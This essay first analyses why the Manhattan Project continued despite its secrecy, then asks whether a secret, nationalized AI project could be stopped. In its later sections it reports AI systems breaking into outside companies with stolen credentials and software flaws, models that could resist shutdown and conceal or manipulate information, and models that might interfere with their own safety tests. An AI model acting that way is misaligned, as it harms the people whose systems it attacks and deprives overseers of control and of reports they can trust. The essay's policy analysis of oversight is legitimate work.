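Arjun Makhijani argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1995 that such fears helped drive the project forward. By his account, the project had taken so much of the country's scarce labor and material that the officials responsible had to show it would have a decisive effect on the war. He cited David Robertson's biography of Byrnes, who later served on the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy. Robertson wrote that Byrnes wanted to use the bomb as quickly as possible to "show results".

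The mechanism is plausible. Wartime secrecy protected the project's managers from questions, but once it ended they would have to account for the money. Congress also investigates failures in open programs, but the legislators who voted for the money share the blame for those. In this case, all but seven or eight legislators could say that nobody had told them about the project. Truman had made this point in his letter to Stimson. Quietly closing the project would not have solved the problem, because the managers would still have had to explain the huge plants and their workers.

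There are also good reasons to doubt that this pressure mattered much. Byrnes was warning about failure, which could also be a sensible reason to check the project or scale it down before spending more. His memorandum also came too late to explain how the project got so large, since it had held the government's highest priority for scarce materials since September 1942, although Madigan's remark shows that the worry was older than the memorandum.

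A U.S. Army history offers a simpler explanation, that no responsible official ever questioned using the bomb if it worked. Stimson said that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the President or any other responsible member of the government suggest that it should not be used. He was defending his own record, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a similar account in 1954. If everyone already meant to finish the bomb and use it, fear of an investigation would have made little difference.

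Truman's behavior also counts against the theory. On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after becoming President, he received his first full briefing from Stimson and Groves, which lasted no more than 45 minutes. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Groves was relieved that Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent". Truman had tried to investigate the cost as a senator, but he didn't seem troubled by it now that he could stop the project. Still, Groves's relief shows that he had been nervous about the money.

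The fear was real, but it probably did more to make officials impatient for a result than to decide whether they continued. The first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, proved that the project was not "an expensive failure", as the Energy Department historian Anders (1988) put it in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*. After that, officials didn't need to bomb a city to show that the money had produced a working weapon, though they might still have wanted to show that the weapon had helped to win the war.

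### What the Alsos mission found

The United States had little reliable intelligence about the German bomb program for most of the war. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee, a small group that included Bush and Groves, thought that if the war dragged on, Germany might have a usable bomb first and America might suffer the first atomic attacks.

Alsos, an American intelligence mission, discovered that this fear was mistaken. The German program never got beyond laboratory work and had failed by mid-1942, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. That was about when Roosevelt put the Army in charge of producing an American bomb. Makhijani writes that by late 1944 it was "entirely apparent" that Germany was not an atomic threat, and that the discovery made no difference to the project.

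The news does not seem to have changed many of the scientists' belief that the bomb was meant for Germany. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that he had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered in May 1945. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered much the same, but thought the scientists had perhaps moved away from the idea as Germany's defeat became more predictable. Either they did not hear what Alsos had found, or they heard it and kept assuming that Germany was the target. It is hard to tell which, because they were recalling events from fifty years earlier.

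Groves made ignorance more likely by dividing the project's information into compartments and keeping the scientists out of discussions about how to use their work.

Legislators had even less chance to reconsider. Officials had gone to the congressional leaders in 1944 partly because they feared a German lead. In his account of the meetings a year later, Patterson did not record anyone mentioning Germany's program. Even if Engel had known about the bomb, he would also have needed to know the secret Alsos findings to ask why the United States was still racing to build it.

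### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project in December 1944 because it had become clear to him that Germany was not going to build a bomb. He told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb, only about what Werner Heisenberg and his German colleagues were doing.

Once he announced his decision, the authorities forbade him to discuss it with his colleagues. This is the clearest example of secrecy helping the project continue, because the people most likely to be persuaded could not hear from him why he had concluded that its purpose was gone.

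But Rotblat put little of the blame on secrecy. In a 1985 article that Makhijani quotes, he wrote that many of his colleagues stayed because of "simple curiosity" about whether their calculations were right. He thought most were content to let others decide what to do with the results. People with those motives might have stayed even if Rotblat had been free to argue with them.

Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left if they had known in 1943 that Japan was the likely target. Nobody can say, but the refugee physicists from Europe were essential in 1943 and had joined because of Hitler, so losing several of them could have delayed the bomb past the end of the war. By December 1944 they had already done much of the difficult work, so a few resignations would probably have had less effect.

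### The reasons that remained

The senior officials had never been concerned only with a German bomb. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that it would be very serious if the enemy got the bomb first, and that using it successfully might decide the war. The Alsos findings removed the first reason for building the bomb but not the second.

The project's leaders had also been considering Japan as a target for some time. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific harbor. If the bomb failed to explode there, it would sink in deep water, and the committee thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Makhijani calls the discussion a "blue-sky exercise", since no bomb was close to ready. But later that year the project chose to carry the bomb on the B-29, which the Air Force did not intend to use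 in Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration". All of this happened before it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb.

Groves gave two accounts of the target that are hard to reconcile. In April 1945 he wrote to Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Years later, Time reported his claim that Roosevelt was ready to order a nuclear attack on Germany on 30 December 1944, when the Battle of the Bulge had stalled the Allied advance. Both could be true if Japan was the plan and Germany the exception. But Wellerstein considers Groves's later recollections self-justifying, so the 1945 statement is better evidence. If the claim about Roosevelt is right, the war in Europe still gave Roosevelt a reason to continue the project after Rotblat had left.

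The war with Japan best explains why the project continued. American troops were fighting Japan until August 1945, and an official who proposed giving up a potentially decisive weapon would have had to justify that to their families. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), dated 23 April, described the project's purpose as winning "the present war more quickly" and saving American lives and money.

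Groves added in the same paragraph that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Officials had been thinking about the postwar world for months. Bush complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (September 1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about postwar atomic relations without consulting his American advisers. Byrnes opposed sharing atomic research with the Soviet Union. Stimson told Truman in April 1945 that the American monopoly could not last, and he hoped for international control. Some historians conclude that the bombings were mainly meant to intimidate Moscow. These papers are better evidence of what officials hoped to gain from the bomb than of why they kept building it, but a lead over the Soviet Union gave them a reason to build it that would still hold after the war.

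Makhijani puts more weight on momentum and calls the project "unstoppable" by late 1944, which seems too strong. The $1.2 billion that Patterson reported in February 1945 was well short of the eventual total of more than $2 billion, so stopping then could still have saved a great deal of money. Truman also later stopped part of the program. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready for use. Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it without the President's express authority. According to the diary of the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, Truman told his cabinet that afternoon that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. Pausing the attacks was much easier than closing the plants, but it shows that the project's managers could not carry on against the President's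 wishes.

Secrecy therefore had a smaller effect than the war. It kept people who might have asked whether to continue from learning what they needed to know. Engel did not know what he was paying for, many scientists did not know the likely target, and Rotblat could not explain why he was leaving. Roosevelt and Stimson, who could weigh all of this information, wanted the bomb.

The continuation of the work after the war also suggests that secrecy was not essential to its survival. Truman announced the bomb's existence on 6 August 1945, and Japan surrendered that month. Both wartime reasons for the project were now gone, and all of Congress knew what it had paid for. In 1946 Congress voted to hand the work to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which went on making bombs. By then, however, many Americans believed the bomb had won the war, whereas in 1944 Congress would have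 been judging an expensive experiment that might fail.

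## Would secrecy make a nationalized AI project easier or harder to stop?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). A nationalized AI project would put development of the most capable AI systems under direct government ownership or command. If officials also kept the project secret, who could stop it?

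### Where things stand in late 2026

Private companies still build the most capable American AI models, and the government has not taken over any of these companies. Earlier in 2026, though, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, against Anthropic. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, publicly discussed nationalization in March. In June President Trump said that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). When *TIME* later asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

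The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalize AI companies, which goes much further than taking a stake in them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he objects to leaving what he calls a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of "oligarchs". Adam Thierer opposes both government control and ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

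Trump has set up new federal bodies since September, when he ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force will not work as a research laboratory, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that Trump's announcement gave it no stated authority over the companies. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from criminals and foreign states, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office that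 month but kept its programs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

News searches found no report of a classified government project to build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but they would probably miss a well-hidden project.

### What the proposals say about secrecy

The best-known account of a government AI project is "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It is mainly a forecast. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred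 researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might become contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or partners in a joint venture.

Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy mainly to prevent theft. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. He thought a private company probably couldn't protect them if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. He thought the government might be able to, by vetting researchers heavily, monitoring them constantly and restricting their freedom to leave. Spying on AI companies is a realistic worry. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*, reports that in October prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where staff often discussed confidential matters, including dealings with the government.

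But Aschenbrenner did not want to hide the AI project from Congress. In a footnote, he said the country "probably shouldn't repeat" the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards legislators, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. He also admitted that hardly anyone had worked out what its checks and balances would be.

His footnote distinguishes hiding a model's weights and training methods from hiding the project's existence, what its models can do and what has gone wrong. Officials could keep the weights and methods secret while telling legislators or the public the rest. Hiding the weights makes a halt more useful, since stopping at home achieves little if a rival already has a copy. That reasoning makes it much harder to justify hiding the project's existence, results or accidents. In practice, officials may struggle to hide only the weights and methods. To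 protect the Manned Orbiting Laboratory's camera, officials misled most of Congress about what the station was for.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe. Too few experts would be able to notice if the developers were losing control of the system, he said, and the people who did control it would gain enormous power before anyone else knew.

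The Manhattan Trap, a 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against any national race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because the beliefs behind such a race make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country overpower all the others, its rivals have a strong reason to start a conflict before that country builds it. The paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by racing whatever the other did.

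### Why a secret project might be easier to stop

Nobody can currently stop American frontier AI with a single decision, because each company decides for itself. A company that waits may fall behind. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called that "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Aschenbrenner raised the same problem in 2024, writing that the leading developers might want to "spend some of our lead" on making AI safe, but that competing companies would first have to coordinate. If they had merged under the government, the President could order the delay.

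The president would have to want to stop the project, and one who started it to beat China seems unlikely to do so. Trump rejected calls to slow development in September and said that "Whoever wins AI wins". Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Amodei did not need to persuade either man before delaying Anthropic's training. In a nationalized project, he would have been an adviser asking permission. A single chain of command would therefore make it possible to stop everything at once, but people who wanted to stop part of the work would lose the power to do it themselves.

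Gibbons is uneasy about individuals holding too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she notes that members of Congress have proposed limiting that authority for a first strike. She sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of the AI companies. Nationalization would transfer their decisions to a president, who at least answers to voters. But if the president kept the project secret, voters could not judge him on it, and Congress would have to find out about it before cutting off its funding.

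Another argument that a nationalized project would be easier to stop is that it has no shareholders or customers to disappoint. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls for licensing and independent safety testing before AI companies sell shares to the public. It warns that Anthropic's computing commitments, together with quarterly forecasts for investors, would discourage any pause, including one that the company's own safety researchers recommended. Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of that, so it would owe roughly $414 billion even if it trained no more models.

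Anthropic's shares had been trading for only eleven days when Amodei announced the first pause, and they rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or they may have been responding to something else. The rise is weak evidence that they would tolerate a halt with no end date. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

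A government project might not escape this pressure either. In Aschenbrenner's version, the companies could stay on as contractors, and their shareholders would want the contracts to continue. Secrecy would help those contractors, because people with security clearances can lobby in private while most critics cannot, as the dispute over the Misty satellite showed. The project would also gain users inside the government. The armed forces have been rapidly adopting Maven, the Pentagon's main AI software for commanders, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Officers who relied on a secret model for planning would probably object to losing it.

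Partial ownership could make a project harder to stop than full ownership or none. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and received no board seat, CoinGape reported. If it bought stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic on similar terms, it would lose money whenever a pause lowered the share price, and it would have no board vote to order a pause. The argument about shareholders therefore works only if the government owns the whole project.

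Secrecy could also save a president from breaking a public promise. He could end a classified project without admitting to voters that it had failed or become dangerous. But Trump has publicly promised that America will lead the world in AI, and hiding one project would not free him from that promise.

A secret halt would also be easy to reverse, since few people would know that anything had stopped. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Reporters, investors and employees can ask him in January what he decided, but nobody outside a classified project could ask the President the same question. Parts of Total Information Awareness resumed under new names even after Congress had publicly banned it, and a secret ban would be even easier to get around.

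### Why it might be harder to stop

The access that outsiders now have to AI companies helps explain Kokotajlo's worry about the small number of experts. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. These findings were public within weeks of Amodei's announcement, although he said that no particular incident or concern had led to the delay.

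Employees can speak as well. Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts. If he had left a classified project, he could have gone to prison for explaining his reasons in any detail. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. A worried researcher might struggle to leave at all under the restrictions Aschenbrenner describes.

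A few independent critics can be enough to stop a program if they have power. Budget officials who knew what the Manned Orbiting Laboratory was for did more to end it than all the outsiders who misunderstood it. A president could give a few budget examiners and scientists full access to an AI project and ask them to argue against it.

Finding such people would be difficult. The budget officials of the 1960s could compare each program with a competitor, whose staff were eager to help. If the government merged the leading AI companies, it would employ most of the people who could judge the project's claims. It could run two rival teams instead, but they would race each other, which the merger was supposed to prevent.

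The project's managers would also control most of the evidence. In the Navy's Avenger program, managers with access to high cost forecasts reported lower ones, and security rules kept the Pentagon's own specialists from checking. Signs that an AI system is unsafe may be much harder to interpret than evidence of a cost overrun. Aschenbrenner imagines officials with "ambiguous" safety measurements considering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A manager who wanted to continue could summarize that evidence honestly and still make continuing look like the better choice.

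The managers of a secret AI project might not have reliable evidence of whether the system is safe, because it might interfere with their tests. Managers of an aircraft program don't have this problem when they check whether the aircraft is overweight. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information". More independent testing would help, but secrecy limits how many people can do it.

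So far, the government has not been open about how it tests the companies' models. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework that lets it examine frontier models for 30 days before release. It classified the tests and the thresholds that decide which models are covered, and it did not publish the framework itself, even though that is unclassified (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy criticized the missing details, and federal agencies soon faced a lawsuit over them (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

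It makes sense to classify some of the tests, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and questions about biological weapons might teach somebody how to make them. It is less clear what security purpose the Pentagon had in November when it removed almost all the names from its AI office's leadership page and declined to say who runs Maven. Officials this reluctant to discuss an acknowledged office would probably say less about a secret one. In a nationalized project, the government would also be testing its own work, whereas now it tests models that somebody else built.

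Companies also control the evidence about their models, and they don't always volunteer it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. So nationalization would not create this problem, and it might even help solve it, because Congress could station inspectors inside a government project. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators similar "employee-like access". Congress's inspectors would need to see the raw results, because legislators who hear only a briefing depend on whoever prepared it.

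Finally, other countries could not tell that a secret project had stopped. Suppose a president halted one because its latest model looked dangerous. Chinese officials would see no change and have no reason to slow down, so American officials would expect China to continue and would soon have a reason to start again. This is the worst form of the trust dilemma described in The Manhattan Trap, because one side has held back and gained nothing from it. Something similar happened in the Second World War, when the Americans went on fearing Germany's bomb program long after it had failed.

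A president who halted the project could tell Beijing, publicly or in private. To be believed, he would have to let inspectors see how far the project had got, which he had been keeping secret. A careful Chinese official would also remember that secret work on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory's camera continued after the program was publicly cancelled, and wonder whether the same thing was happening again.

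A president who feared his own project's model might stop the project whatever China did. He might prefer to do so secretly so that China wouldn't speed up to take advantage, in which case secrecy would make him more willing to stop.

### Who would raise the alarm?

The best recent evidence on how outsiders learn about dangerous AI comes from a series of break-ins in 2026. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own AI was responsible. It announced the AI's role on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

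The table draws on the list of incidents in KTVU's report. The last column is a judgment about how each alarm would have worked if the AI had belonged to a classified project.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | If the project had been classified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own AI | The victim would notice but might never learn who did it |
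| Claude broke into three organizations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July | Managers could do the same review and keep the result secret |
| Meta's Muse broke into a company | Meta explained in August that a mistake during outside testing had given the model internet access | The testing firm could report it only to people with clearances |
| Gemini broke into three companies | Google disclosed it after a newspaper's inquiry | Officials could refuse to answer the newspaper |
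| AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website | The research lab Transluce described the attempts in a blog post | Outsiders might see the attempts but would have less to compare them with |

Transluce said the tactics in the Canadian attempts resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently blame OpenAI. It could make that comparison because it had earlier incidents to study. Researchers who had never heard of a secret project would have nothing to compare its agents' behavior with.

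Two companies later announced that they were holding back. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. In November Anthropic announced its training delay and said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. By then, publicity about the break-ins had increased the pressure on the whole industry, but it is hard to say how much that affected either decision. Researchers on a classified project could also warn their managers, as OpenAI's did, but the managers would have less to fear from ignoring them, because the researchers could not go to the press.

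The victim of a break-in could report it but would be in a weak position, because officials could blame foreign hackers, much as they once passed off OXCART crashes as accidents involving other aircraft. A foreign victim might be harder for officials to deal with, since a government such as Canada's does not have to keep American secrets and has its own investigators.

A well-run secret project might avoid such break-ins by keeping its models off the internet, which would make it safer. But then only the staff would find out if a model tried to break out of its limits. They would have to take their concerns to managers, an inspector general or the few legislators who knew about the project. Honest analysts on the Avenger program took their concerns to managers, without success.

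The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report, and its tasks include examining how people report AI-related hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News. If it recommends a reporting system, the most useful addition for this problem would be a requirement that the system also cover government-run models.

### How AI differs from bombs and aircraft

Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She writes that a nuclear weapon causes harm directly, while an AI model causes harm later, when somebody misuses it after a company has released it. She quotes two experts who say that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a general and improvable technology.

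This is a good objection to treating today's AI companies as if they were building a bomb. It applies less to a secret government project, because the government might never release its model. The danger would then come from theft, from the government's own use of the model, or from losing control of it.

Her objection does suggest that "stopping" is less simple for AI than for a bomb. Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed the initial training of the next one, and would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to help research future models. Customers would soon notice if Anthropic broke the first commitment, but they could not easily check the other two. A classified project has no public release to pause, so only insiders could tell whether it had stopped any of its work.

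A cancelled AI project would also be easier to restart than a cancelled aircraft or space station. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory's contractors broke up their teams within months, and Lockheed had orders to destroy OXCART's tooling, so restarting either program would have taken years. An AI project's weights fit on storage drives, and another agency with enough chips could be using the model again within days. The contractor for Total Information Awareness's prototype continued its work almost as easily once it had a new sponsor. To be sure that an AI project had ended, somebody would have to delete every copy of the weights, and it is very hard to prove that nobody kept one.

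On the other hand, a tightly guarded project would have few copies of its model's weights to delete. No president can recall weights once a company has published them. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives the government its best chance of stopping the project completely, if it wants to.

The core research team would also be small. Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred people, compared with the 120,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project. Ending the project would put few researchers out of work, and the government could rent the data centers to companies for other uses. Few members of Congress would have jobs in their districts to protect. But a small team also has fewer people who might complain, and resignations may matter less as AI does more of the research. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will have replaced most of the laboratories' employees by the time superintelligence arrives.

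The project's buildings would be much harder to hide than its researchers. Aschenbrenner predicts a computer cluster costing a trillion dollars, more than the Pentagon's entire budget request for fiscal year 2025. No official could hide that spending from Congress under a heading like "expediting production". More likely, the project would be publicly known but its real capabilities would be secret, as with the Manned Orbiting Laboratory.

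But Congress might not have to vote on such a sum, because companies are already paying for enormous data centers. Anthropic's reported commitments alone come to more than half a trillion dollars. A president who took over or rented some of that capacity could run a secret project for a fraction of the cost of building new data centers, and would have to ask appropriators for much less money. Satellite photographs would still show the buildings, but not whether the computers inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

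The most serious difference may be the speed of AI development. Officials took 31 months to end OXCART, and Misty lasted for years after the Senate Intelligence Committee turned against it. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, a 31-month argument would usually last at least two and a half times as long as the lead. Legislators who reviewed the project once a year would be discussing a model its developers had already replaced.

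Rapid progress would make an AI project easier to stop in one way. Each new model requires a separate, expensive training run, so every few months the President could decline to start the next run and still have the last model. An aircraft program offers fewer such opportunities, and cancelling one halfway through leaves nothing that can fly.

If officials stopped a secret AI project, the last model they trusted would be about the only substitute available. Officials who cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory and OXCART could point to another satellite or aircraft that would do most of the same job, usually for less money. Situational Awareness claims that superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. An official who believes that cannot switch to something cheaper. The last trusted model would be enough for a pause of some months, but over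 several years a rival could overtake it, unless the rival had also agreed to stop and let others verify that it had.

The reason for stopping an AI project would also be different. Officials ended the earlier secret programs mostly because they cost too much or duplicated something else. People who want to be able to stop an AI project are usually thinking of one that works very well and has become dangerous. The nearest precedent is Truman's order in August 1945, which halted the atomic bombing but left the plants that made the bombs running.
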